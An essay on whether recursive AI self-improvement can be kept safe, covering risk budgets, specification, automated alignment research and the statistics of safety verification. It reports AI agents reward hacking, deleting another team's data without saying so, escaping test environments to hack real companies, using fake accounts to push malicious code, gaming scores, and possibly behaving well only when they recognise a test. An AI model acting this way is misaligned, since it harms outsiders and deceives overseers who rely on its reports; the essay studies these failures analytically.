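If the risk is 1% every generation, the chance that humanity survives n generations is 0.99ⁿ. That is 90% for ten generations, 50% for 69, and 37% for 100. A lower constant risk only delays the decline. At one in a million per generation, the chance of survival would fall to 50% after nearly 700,000 generations and continue falling.

Now suppose the first generation carries the same 1% risk but each later one is half as risky as the one before, so the risks are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on. These risks never add up to more than 2%, and the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. As long as no single generation is certain to cause a catastrophe, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely exactly when the risks add up to a finite total.

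The risk doesn't need to fall that fast to be bearable in practice. Suppose it were 1% in the first generation, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. The sum of the risks would grow without limit, and the chance of survival would fall towards zero, but slowly. It would still be 95% after 100 generations and 87% after a million.

To keep the total risk under 1% over 100 generations, a laboratory could allow about 0.01%, or one in ten thousand, for each generation. It could also allocate half of the remaining risk budget to each new generation, which would keep the total under 1% indefinitely. But it would then have to show that the risk was below one in 100,000 by the tenth generation and below one in 100 million by the twentieth.

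The time between generations also matters. If a new generation arrived every week and each carried a 1% risk, humanity would have only a 59% chance of getting through the first year. This may overstate the danger, since a generation developed in a week would probably be a smaller step than one developed in a year, and so might carry less risk. If danger comes from growth in capability, a risk budget per doubling of capability would make more sense than one per model, because a laboratory could meet a per-model budget just by releasing fewer, larger upgrades.

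Nobody knows what h is, and this uncertainty changes the chance of survival. Suppose it is equally likely that every generation is perfectly safe or that every generation carries a 2% risk. The average risk is still 1%, but the chance of surviving 100 generations is now 57% instead of 37%, because a safe process stays safe. Each generation humanity survives is also some evidence that the process is safe. This is less comforting than it sounds, because a risky process that has been lucky so far looks the same as a safe one.

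Yudkowsky's tolerance for risk makes sense only because the AGI in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* performs a single act that ends the danger from everyone else, so nobody has to take the same gamble again. A laboratory that planned to keep building successors could not justify the same tolerance. Even the 5% risk he thinks would be within reach, if repeated with each generation, would leave humanity with less than an even chance of avoiding catastrophe after fourteen generations.

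A risk budget that allows a 1% chance of killing everyone alive means about 80 million deaths on average, as many as in a very large war. Slate Star Codex gives an argument for a much lower budget. The human population has multiplied billions of times since an imagined Adam and Eve, and it might do so again if people settle the galaxy. With so many lives still to come, humanity should perhaps avoid unnecessary risks, as a person does by not riding motorcycles. People who expect AI to cure diseases and end poverty can fairly reply that delay also kills. Whoever sets the budget has to weigh both concerns, and a laboratory that stands to profit from going ahead is a poor choice for that role.

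### Is a floor easier to specify than human values?

Goertzel thinks humanity can be kept above a safe floor, since an AI need not share our values to leave us unharmed. He adds that even to help us thrive, an AI would have to care about only a relevant subset of what we care about, so nobody would have to translate all of human morality into a form a machine could use.

A list of things that must not happen to humanity fits on a page, but each of them could come about in more ways than anyone can list. To keep humanity above the floor, the makers of a successor AI have to rule out all of those ways, including the ones that only the successor could think of.

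One response is to give up on listing harms and limit how much the AI changes anything. Researchers call this a low-impact specification. The AI would choose the action a with the highest value of

U(a) − μ·D(a)

where U is how well the action does the job, D is how far the world after the action differs from the world as it would have been had the AI done nothing, and μ sets how heavily difference counts. Asked to keep a reservoir full, an AI without the second term might divert a river. With it, the AI would do better to mend the leaks.

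The first problem is defining D. Every action changes countless things, down to the positions of air molecules, so D has to weight differences by how much they matter. If people supply the weights, they are writing down their values again, which they had hoped to avoid. Some versions instead penalise an action for making states of the world unreachable, or for changing how well the AI could pursue a range of other goals. This is cleverer because it counts both irreversible damage and a grab for power as large impacts without anyone having to list them.

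This approach still has problems. If an AI cures a patient, the patient's survival is itself a difference from the world in which the AI did nothing, so a badly built measure would reward the AI for undoing it. A million AIs that each have a small impact can have a large one together. μ is also hard to set, because the AI is effectively unconstrained if it is too low and does nothing if it is too high.

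MIRI's *AGI Ruin* illustrates the last point with a sponge, which is extremely safe but won't prevent a careless laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Self-improvement makes the problem worse because designing a more capable successor is about as high-impact as an action can be. A limit strict enough to rule out catastrophe would probably rule out the successor too. Low-impact rules seem better suited to an AI that does bounded work, such as checking a piece of code, than to one that runs the whole self-improvement process.

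Banning harmful plans one at a time runs into a problem described in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If an AI judges plan X best and its makers penalize everything they think of as X, the AI may next choose X′, the plan most like X that does not trigger the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the AI chose the banned behaviour because it scored highly on the AI's goal, and a plan that closely resembles it will usually score highly too.

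The standard example is an AI that has to make people happy. Suppose it gives a score of 100 to dosing everyone with heroin, 99 to a related drug, 98 to another, and so on down to 60 for helping people lead good lives. If its makers ban heroin, it chooses the related drug. To make it help people lead good lives, they must ban every plan that scores above 60, including drugs that no chemist has made yet. A more capable successor can think of more plans, so a list of bans that worked for one generation may fail for the next.

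This doesn't happen in every setting. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who bans the centre square can check the other eight and be sure that none is equivalent to it. Chess is far too large to check this way, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching its criteria for a good position. The problem appears when an AI searches for ways to reach a goal, the world is too complicated for anyone to check every plan similar to a banned one, and the AI doesn't fully grasp what people value. Similarly, when a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses move to whatever the letter of the law still permits.

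*Nearest unblocked strategy* uses the word "poisonous" to show why an AI's makers can't just tell it to avoid anything bad. "Poisonous" seems like one simple idea to us, but the set of molecules that poison people has an extremely complicated boundary, and a few labelled examples would not define it. "Catastrophic" is presumably even harder to define. The article does concede that one instruction would be enough if the AI's concept of "low-value" covered everything that really is of low value.

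That concession matters more now than it used to. Current models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and have a decent grasp of words like "poisonous", and even "catastrophe". Most would object to the heroin plan without a rule against heroin. So the systems that laboratories build are no longer guided only by a score and a list of bans. But a model can understand what people mean and still not act on it, and its understanding is likely to be weakest in situations nobody has written about, which is where a successor would take us.

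The article recommends letting the AI use only the kinds of plan that people have actively approved, instead of every kind they haven't banned. This is much safer, and it works for routine tasks. But it suits RSI poorly, because the reason for letting an AI design its successor is that it may find something people would not have thought of. A laboratory could approve each new kind of plan as it came up, but then reviewers would again be approving plans they no longer understand.

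Whether a floor is easier to specify therefore depends on who uses the specification. People judging a proposed successor can work with a short list of excluded outcomes much more easily than with a theory of human values. The same list offers little protection as an instruction to a powerful AI that searches for the best plan the list allows. Using the list only as a test helps, but not completely, because a laboratory that keeps redesigning its successor until it passes is also searching for the nearest design whose faults the test misses.

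### Conitzer's working group

Conitzer saw how hard this is when the group he joined in October 2026 tried to write conditions for proceeding with RSI. The group's leader wanted the conditions to be specific, concrete and achievable. One member objected to this framing and dropped out. The others stayed after assurances that the exercise wasn't rigged to produce a particular answer, though they had been sceptical since the introductions. They expected that several conditions would have to hold at once, and over two sessions they listed many in a spreadsheet.

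The members soon found that they had not agreed on how much of the work AI had to do before the process counted as RSI. Conitzer thinks this disagreement came from a deeper one about what would happen if the process took off. He sorts the members' expectations into three levels.

At the first level, RSI produces a much more capable version of today's AI. It hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily, but it affects the physical world only through the kinds of connection that already exist. A specification can then be quite concrete. People would harden computer systems, including the automated laboratories they are now building, and could check that they had done so.

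At the second level, AI acts in the physical world on its own. It might run factories that build robots, have the robots build more factories, and send out space probes, but it would still reason in terms that people can follow. The condition about probes becomes a serious one at this level. People could still say what they wanted to exclude, but the list would be long, and they would constantly worry that the AI might find a close variant of an excluded action that the list didn't cover.

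At the third level, the AI understands the world in a fundamentally different way from humans, who watch things change without grasping what is going on. Even an AI that wanted our opinion could not get a useful one. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog that has never been abroad whether you should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can tell you whether it would rather have dinner or go to the park first, but that doesn't help you much with the decision.

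Some people deny that a third level is possible because they believe human intelligence is universal, meaning that we can eventually understand anything, even if slowly. Conitzer is not so sure. He imagines an alien with no feel for ordinary mechanics that could calculate the result of any experiment with moving objects yet never conceive of the wheel. Humans may be in a similar position with quantum physics, able to predict the results of experiments but unable to conceive of much that the physics makes possible.

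He doesn't know how anyone would show which level to expect, and doubts that many people have tried. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that for most people ordinary bottlenecks would still set the pace of life, which he reads as a forecast well short of the third level. A book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares comes closer to that level. In their story, an AI begins to think in something like a different language, and safeguards that checked for bad thoughts in the old language miss them in the new one. A list of forbidden plans would fail in the same way, because people can only forbid plans they can describe.

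Conitzer's own condition is that people should first be able to think clearly about these questions. Securing computer systems, though hard, would not satisfy him. This may be asking too much, because nobody can map in advance a way of thinking that lies beyond human concepts. If RSI leads to the third level, his condition might never be met.

One could instead define the floor entirely by things people do understand about themselves, such as whether they are alive, healthy and free to refuse. At the third level, that would work better than any list of forbidden technologies because it does not depend on knowing what the AI is doing. But it could still miss harms that people would not think to rule out, just as a dog writing such a floor would rule out hunger, pain and being shut in but would not think of being neutered.

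## Achieving it: building the first self-improving systems safely

A floor with a few gaps would still be worth having if a laboratory could build a system that stayed above it. Some people expect laboratories to manage this without much effort, and others think they never will. They disagree mainly about what a powerful AI would do if its makers got its goals wrong and whether the makers would get a second try.

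### If alignment fails, the floor might hold anyway

The most relaxed view is that a misaligned AI would probably leave us alone. Its goals would sometimes conflict with ours, as those of many other species do, but species rarely set out to exterminate each other. Humans could get rid of bees, but we protect them because they pollinate our crops. We avoid jellyfish because swimming away is easier than killing them all, and we hardly notice plankton. An AI might likewise cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us. Greater capability needn't change that, since it would make cooperation and avoidance easier, not just killing.

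It's true that an AI being able to destroy us doesn't mean it would, and people do sometimes confuse the two. The comparison with animals is weaker evidence. Most species get along because they rarely meet, whereas a powerful AI would start out in our buildings, using our electricity. Humans have wiped out rainforest species without any hostility, because we wanted the land. And unlike jellyfish, we could build a second AI to compete with the first, which gives the first a reason to stop us.

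Some of the happier outcomes would breach the safe floor too. Cooperation with AI might turn out to mean domestication, which has arguably been good for Bengal cats but leaves them without control over their future. If AI looked after humanity on the same terms, everyone might be alive and comfortable, but humanity would lack the control over its future that the safe floor requires.

There is a decent case that misalignment would not always be fatal, but a laboratory that relied on this would need to be lucky again with every later generation of AI.

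### The case for careful engineering

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune writes that he has lost sleep over the dangers but thinks the benefits will outweigh them. He recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company working on self-improving AI. One of his reasons is that superintelligence could cure diseases and create abundance. Another is that somebody will build self-improving AI whatever he does, so people who care about safety should be involved. These may be good reasons to take part, but they would be just as good if success were unlikely.

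Clune's remaining reason does bear on the odds, because the methods that let AI improve itself can also search for its faults. He has worked on systems that automatically generate many kinds of attack on a model, or have a model explore its own capabilities, so that developers can find and patch weaknesses. Amodei's belief that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger depends on similar optimism that more effort will bring progress.

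Language models learn about AI partly from stories and essays in which AI turns on its makers, and some experiments suggest that this affects how the models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on different mixtures of text, then gave them thousands of imaginary situations with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, the model had to design its successor, and could make it either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own values.

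A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. When researchers added invented documents about AIs behaving well, about 1% of the training text, the rate fell to 9%. It also fell from 40% to 6% on a separate set of questions for which they had written no matching documents. Much of the difference remained after later safety training, and the average score on seven tests of general ability fell by at most four percentage points.

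That is a large effect for an intervention that needs few resources. But the models were only choosing between two written answers, and a model that chooses the right answer may behave differently when carrying out a task.

### The case that it is out of reach

Yudkowsky and Soares think that no amount of care would be enough with present methods. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from the fact that developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals themselves. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Evolution shaped humans to seek out food rich in energy, and we went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. Training an AI to be helpful might similarly leave it wanting something only loosely related to helpfulness. Its makers might not notice until it had options it never had in training.

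Engineers usually deal with surprises like this by letting things break and then fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares object that nobody can safely test whether an AI strong enough to take over would do so. Engineers would have to rely on what they learned from weaker systems, and they might not survive their first mistake with a strong one.

Both sides can accept the results of Tice and colleagues, but they disagree about how far such lessons apply to later models. Someone who agrees with Clune expects the next model to be much like the last, so that fixes accumulate. Yudkowsky and Soares expect things to change once an AI could win a conflict with humanity, because its good behaviour until then may have depended on having no better option. Tests of today's models alone can't settle this, since none of them could win such a conflict.

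Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written about AI control for more than a decade, doubts that any method could work. He argues that people cannot fully predict, explain or control something much more intelligent than themselves. He compares a superintelligence that stays safe forever to a perpetual motion machine, because it would have to keep changing without ever making a disastrous error.

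This is a strong argument against anyone who guarantees safety, but a risk budget doesn't require a guarantee. Humanity can have a good chance of surviving indefinitely if the risk falls fast enough from one generation to the next. To show that the floor is unreachable, Yampolskiy would need to show that the risk can't fall that fast, which is much harder than showing that it can't be zero.

### How often current models cheat

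Laboratories would start the process with models that already misbehave, though mostly in minor ways. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan tested 20 models and averaged each one's results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The worst results were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

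*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the task. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tests models on cybersecurity problems and counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. In its July results, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looks for cheating may miss some. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of AISI's runs, but it tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly,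 according to figures cited in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026).

None of these numbers is a probability of catastrophe. If a laboratory ran GPT-6.2 Astra a million times on tasks like Gray Swan's, it would expect about 8,000 cheats, but quite possibly none would do lasting damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. Its automatic classifier rated 3.4% of them severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and most of the rest negligible or minor. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people presumably post about the incidents that annoyed them most, so the 3.4% is weak evidence about ordinary use.

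A very dangerous AI could also have a low rate. If it were waiting for a chance to take over, it would have every reason to behave perfectly in a test, and could score 0%.

The rates do show that developers can't yet get models to respect limits reliably. The same habit could do more damage in a more capable model, and The Decoder reports that AISI warned the consequences could grow even if the rate stayed constant. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were apparently just trying to do well on the test. InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August, which found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

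On the other hand, Google's two models differ almost eightfold in how much they cheat, so cheating is not a fixed property of AI. AISI thinks it depends largely on how developers train a model. Engineers could therefore try to reduce cheating by changing the training, if they have time.

### Letting AI do the alignment research

The main plan for finding that time is to have AI do the alignment research. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, proposed a version of it in 2022. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, describe how it might go:

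1. Humans build Agent 0, which is good enough to do useful safety research, and establish that it is not scheming, meaning that it is not secretly pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on how to align Agent 1, which is somewhat more capable.
3. Together they collect the evidence into an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the laboratory deploys Agent 1, whose jobs include helping to align Agent 2. The process then repeats.

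Humans do less of the work each time. At first they choose the questions, interpret the results and assemble the evidence. Later the agents invent their own methods and assemble most of the safety case, while the humans act more like a funder reading its grantees' reports.

This approach is attractive because humans never have to align a superintelligence directly. They have to align one system roughly as capable as they are, and each system then has to align a successor only slightly more capable than itself. Safety research would speed up along with everything else.

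### Anthropic's April experiment

Anthropic tried part of this in April 2026. The problem it chose was whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, as humans would have to do with a superintelligence. A small "teacher" model labels examples, and a stronger "student" model learns from the labels, mistakes included. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (s − w)/(c − w)

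Here w is the weak teacher's score, c is the student's score when it learns from correct answers, and s is the student's score when it learns from the teacher's labels. If w is 60, c is 80 and s is 75, the PGR is 0.75.

Anthropic reports that two human researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. According to The Decoder, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, each with its own workspace, a deliberately vague starting direction, and access to a shared forum and an evaluation server. They reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

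The agents worked several times as many hours as two people could in a week, so the comparison isn't quite even. The result is still impressive, since few laboratories could hire a researcher for $22 an hour. Anthropic says the agents designed every experiment themselves.

But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, which turned an open question about alignment into a score the agents could raise. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) reports that the agents also found ways to game the scoring. The models in the experiment were tiny, and Anthropic concedes that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells. The Decoder reported in its headline that the results vanished in production.

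A follow-up in August did better on transfer. Anthropic had Claude train models to reduce measured failures such as deception and sycophancy. Claude's best method against deception still worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate test with longer conversations. It also beat ideas from experienced researchers. But people had again supplied the benchmarks, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

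The shared forum may be a weakness in this kind of project. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on whether cheating spreads between them. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. On a new problem with no record of other agents' attempts, agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again (70%) than those that had seen an empty record (32%). A laboratory that runs thousands of research agents would need to keep other agents from seeing cheats as well as catch them.

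### Mistakes that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent ever tried to sabotage it. Their concern here is a laboratory that fails to align its next model but is confident it has succeeded, rather than one that can't find a way to align the model and knows it.

Laboratories have to test alignment indirectly, because they cannot give a dangerous AI the chance to cause a disaster and see what happens. They use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the real system. Experts often get such judgements wrong. For example, physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea.

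Physicists corrected the error because later experiments exposed it. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, have been worse at correcting theirs. In alignment, a laboratory might discover its error only after deploying a misaligned AI.

Human alignment researchers face all of this too, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI would make it worse. Training rewards an AI for work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI also makes mistakes that a human wouldn't, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers would have far more papers to read, and might eventually face arguments they could not follow. Once agents invent their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure would affect all the later research that relied on it.

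Even if every paper were sound, the laboratory could combine them wrongly. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the next model is scheming. Agents then produce ten favourable papers, each twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the laboratory's estimate drops to about 0.02%.

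Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models work, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. If it is wrong, the suspicion stays at 20%, so the overall chance of scheming is at least 10% of 20%, or 2%. That is about eighty times the first figure. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely reduce the 2%. This matters more when copies of one model write all the papers, because the copies share training data and probably blind spots.

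Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, neither of which is ready. A laboratory could train agents on research tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't. But without a way to check the harder tasks, it could not tell whether this had worked. The laboratory could instead break a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AIs debate and asking a human to settle the decisive point. Some of the smaller judgements would still be hard, and existing methods have no good way to combine them when their uncertainties are linked.

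This account of how a laboratory could fool itself is persuasive, but it doesn't show how often that would happen. Its examples of current models making false claims about their work are all cases that people caught, and the errors reviewers miss are inherently hard to count.

### What defenders of the plan can say

The best argument for automating alignment research is that safety will fall behind if AI speeds up capabilities research while humans do the safety research alone. Anthropic gives this as its reason for automating the work. An imperfect AI researcher may be better than too few human ones, provided that people don't mistake its output for proof.

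Leike has also argued that checking research is easier than doing it, so humans could supervise work they could not have produced. This is clearly true of mathematical proofs and code with good tests. Bowkis and colleagues deny that it holds for the judgements that matter most, and the history of the aether supports them. A laboratory could still give agents the checkable work and keep the rest for people. The two kinds of work can't be separated perfectly, since even an agent that runs routine tests must decide which behaviours to look for, but an imperfect division can still be useful.

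A more ambitious reply is that good judgement will come with general ability. Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview in which Amodei suggests that training on a growing range of mostly checkable tasks will carry over to other kinds of work. Models have become good at writing, which has no answer key, but developers could train for it directly because people can tell good writing from bad fairly reliably. Nobody can yet judge as reliably whether a body of evidence shows that a superhuman AI is safe, so developers can't train for that in the same way.

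Bowkis and colleagues don't want to abandon the plan either. They suggest testing agents on research questions that scientists answered after the agents' training data ended, so the agents haven't seen the answers. They also suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Either test would give a laboratory some idea of how much its reviewers miss.

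Conitzer objects to the final handover. If the AI that takes over alignment research is the last one humans align, he thinks fully automated alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms, because humans must still do the most important part, aligning that AI, themselves. He sees a possible exception in an AI that could simulate people faithfully, which might keep consulting the simulations after real people were no longer involved. But nobody can build such simulations now, and an imperfect one would be another part of the AI that humans had to get right.

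Defenders can answer that the handover could be gradual, with humans staying involved through several generations and correcting Agent 1 or Agent 2 if something looked wrong. That helps as long as they understand the work and have time to act. It also means Agent 0 doesn't have to be perfect, though it's a separate problem whether small faults would shrink or grow over many generations. Conitzer agrees that people need to stay involved to make good judgements, since in the past two years alone leading models have shown several new safety failures that he isn't sure anyone clearly foresaw. But he thinks this may be hard if RSI takes off, because the process could be too fast or the judgements too complex. He also doubts that humans would get the last step right while they understand the scenarios that worry them so poorly. He regards automated alignment as better than nothing if RSI goes ahead,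 but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". His impression is that the people keenest on the idea don't feel ready for RSI today.

The plan therefore looks most promising where it is least automated. Claude can already do useful safety research when people choose the question and can check the answer. There is much less evidence to support handing it those decisions too, and a laboratory would be under the most pressure to do so when new generations of AI were arriving faster and its reviewers could no longer keep up.

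### Could partial safety make things worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, question an assumption shared by everyone discussed so far, that a safety measure helps at least a little. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first. She may break a bone if she falls now, but a fall from higher up may kill her, so you shouldn't give her the chalk.

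They think AI safety may be like the chalk. Their argument assumes that a serious failure is certain at some point, that a failure will probably be worse if the AI is more powerful, and that safety measures postpone the first failure until the AI is more powerful. If we also shouldn't do what we expect to make matters worse, then we shouldn't make AI safer.

The argument depends on the assumption that failure is certain. Let p be the chance that a serious failure ever happens and D the damage we expect if it does, so the expected damage is p × D. If p is 1 whatever anyone does, safety measures can affect only D, and a measure that raises D is harmful. But if a measure cuts p from 100% to 10% and makes a failure five times as bad, it halves the expected damage. If it made a failure fifty times as bad, the expected damage would rise fivefold. If failure isn't certain, the philosophers' conclusion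 might hold for some measures but not others, and we would have to assess each one.

Cappelen and colleagues weaken their argument to allow for uncertainty about how bad a failure would be, but they still treat a failure as certain. They defend this by arguing that safety can't keep pace with growing power. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Safety also requires ever greater precision, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. And even if AI's power to protect grew along with its power to harm, chance would sometimes give the advantage to harm.

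These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make one certain. The paper defines "failure" as an event that kills at least 10,000 people, and it admits that a superintelligence might ignore us, as we ignore ants. It gives this as a reason nobody can be sure of an AI Armageddon. The same doubt seems to apply, at least a little, to the smaller disaster it counts as a failure.

Another assumption, that added safety will be used to take more risk, is easier to avoid in practice. Chalk is dangerous because the climber uses it to go higher, and it would make her safer if she used it only to hold on where she was. A laboratory could likewise adopt a safety measure without treating it as permission to build a more powerful system, although a laboratory with a rival three months behind would find that difficult.

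The argument is strongest against measures that remove small failures without removing their cause. Suppose a laboratory trains its model until it no longer cheats on any test the engineers can see, but the model still cheats when it expects nobody to notice. The engineers would lose the minor incidents that might have warned them, and would build a more capable successor with the same flaw.

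## Verifying it: knowing that a successor is safe

Engineers who have trained away all the cheating they can see still don't know what their model does when it predicts that nobody will notice. They can try to find out by testing or by proof. To test a successor, they run it in a sample of situations and count the failures. To prove something about it, they describe the system mathematically and show that a stated failure cannot happen in any case the description covers. The real system may differ from that description, so the proof may not apply to it. Testing avoids this problem because it uses the real system, but it can miss failures in situations nobody thought to try.

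Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for a check that guarantees its results, such as a proof checker, and call less reliable checks "judges". By these definitions, laboratories currently assess safety almost entirely with judges.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a successor will fail in a proportion p of the situations it meets later, and each test is drawn at random from those situations. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If pn is 3, that chance is about 5%. So a laboratory that sees no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

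A hundred clean tests therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is below one in a million, a laboratory needs about three million clean tests. If one test fails, it needs about 4.7 million tests in total.

A company that can run thousands of copies of a model at once may be able to run three million tests. But those tests limit the estimated failure rate per task, whereas a risk budget limits the danger from a whole generation. If a laboratory starts with a 1% budget and gives each generation half of what remains, it has to keep the tenth generation's risk below about one in 100,000. If that generation performed a million tasks in which it could do irreparable harm, the failure rate per task would have to be below one in 100 billion, which would take 300 billion tests without a failure to show.

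Aircraft designers have a similar problem. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours, and nobody can fly three billion hours to test a design, so designers rely on backups. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand times, and fail independently, they fail together once in a million, and a few thousand tests of each without a failure would be decent evidence of this. But a successor that looks for a way past one safeguard may find a plan that gets past both, so a laboratory can't assume that they fail independently.

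The rule of three also holds only if reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, n clean tests support a limit of 6/n instead of 3/n. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how hard it can be to notice them all. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found a set of transcripts it had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

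Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. It found no further incidents as severe as the four it knew about. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, but three in 141,000 is one in 47,000. The second rate is a much better guide to how Claude behaves in such tests with internet access, because Claude presumably had no chance to break into anything in most of the 481 million transcripts.

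### When tests differ from real use

Laboratories also can't test a successor on a random sample of the situations it will face. It will meet new users and tools, and perhaps opportunities that no earlier system had. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

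In one case, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The rate of nine in 43, or 21%, is surely higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the task invited hacking. But if AISI had switched off the internet, it would have recorded no harm to outsiders.

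Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason. The models may have been better trained, or they may have been better at recognising a test. Good results alone can't settle the disagreement, because both explanations predict them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of its own models, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

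Suppose a model recognises a proportion q of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining (1 − q)n tests provide evidence about its behaviour when it thinks the situation is real, so the limit becomes 3/((1 − q)n). If the model recognises 99% of tests, three million tests without a failure show only that its failure rate in situations it thinks are real is below one in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, they provide no evidence about that rate. Nobody knows q, so this limit can't be calculated in practice.

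Researchers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use, and can try to suppress the activity inside a model that occurs when it recognises a test. Both methods should help tests reveal everyday misbehaviour. A realistic chance to take over a laboratory is much harder to stage, because a model clever enough to exploit it may also doubt that it is real.

### Scrivens's theorem

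Passing one successor is a different task from passing an endless series of them. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A gate accepts or rejects each proposal. At step n, let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts a proposal if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the chance that it accepts one if it is safe. Scrivens wants the gate to meet two conditions:

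δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite

A system has some chance of never accepting an unsafe change if its false acceptance rates add up to a finite total over all the changes it considers. To keep improving indefinitely, it also needs the rates at which it accepts safe changes to add up without limit. A gate that rejects every change would meet the first condition, but the system would never improve.

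Scrivens then considers gates that score each proposal and accept the ones that look safe. As long as the scores of safe and unsafe proposals overlap, every such gate obeys

TPR ≤ C·δ^β

where β is between 0 and 1 and C depends on how different the two groups are. Wherever the gate sets its threshold, it lets through some unsafe proposals along with the safe ones. It can make false acceptances rarer by raising the threshold, but then it also rejects more and more of the safe proposals.

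For example, suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. Then β = 2/3 and C ≈ 2.72 are valid choices. If the laboratory makes δₙ fall as 1/n², the risks have a finite sum, but TPRₙ is at most 2.72/n^(4/3), and these bounds add up to less than ten. The gate would therefore accept fewer than ten improvements on average, even if every proposal were safe and the system ran forever.

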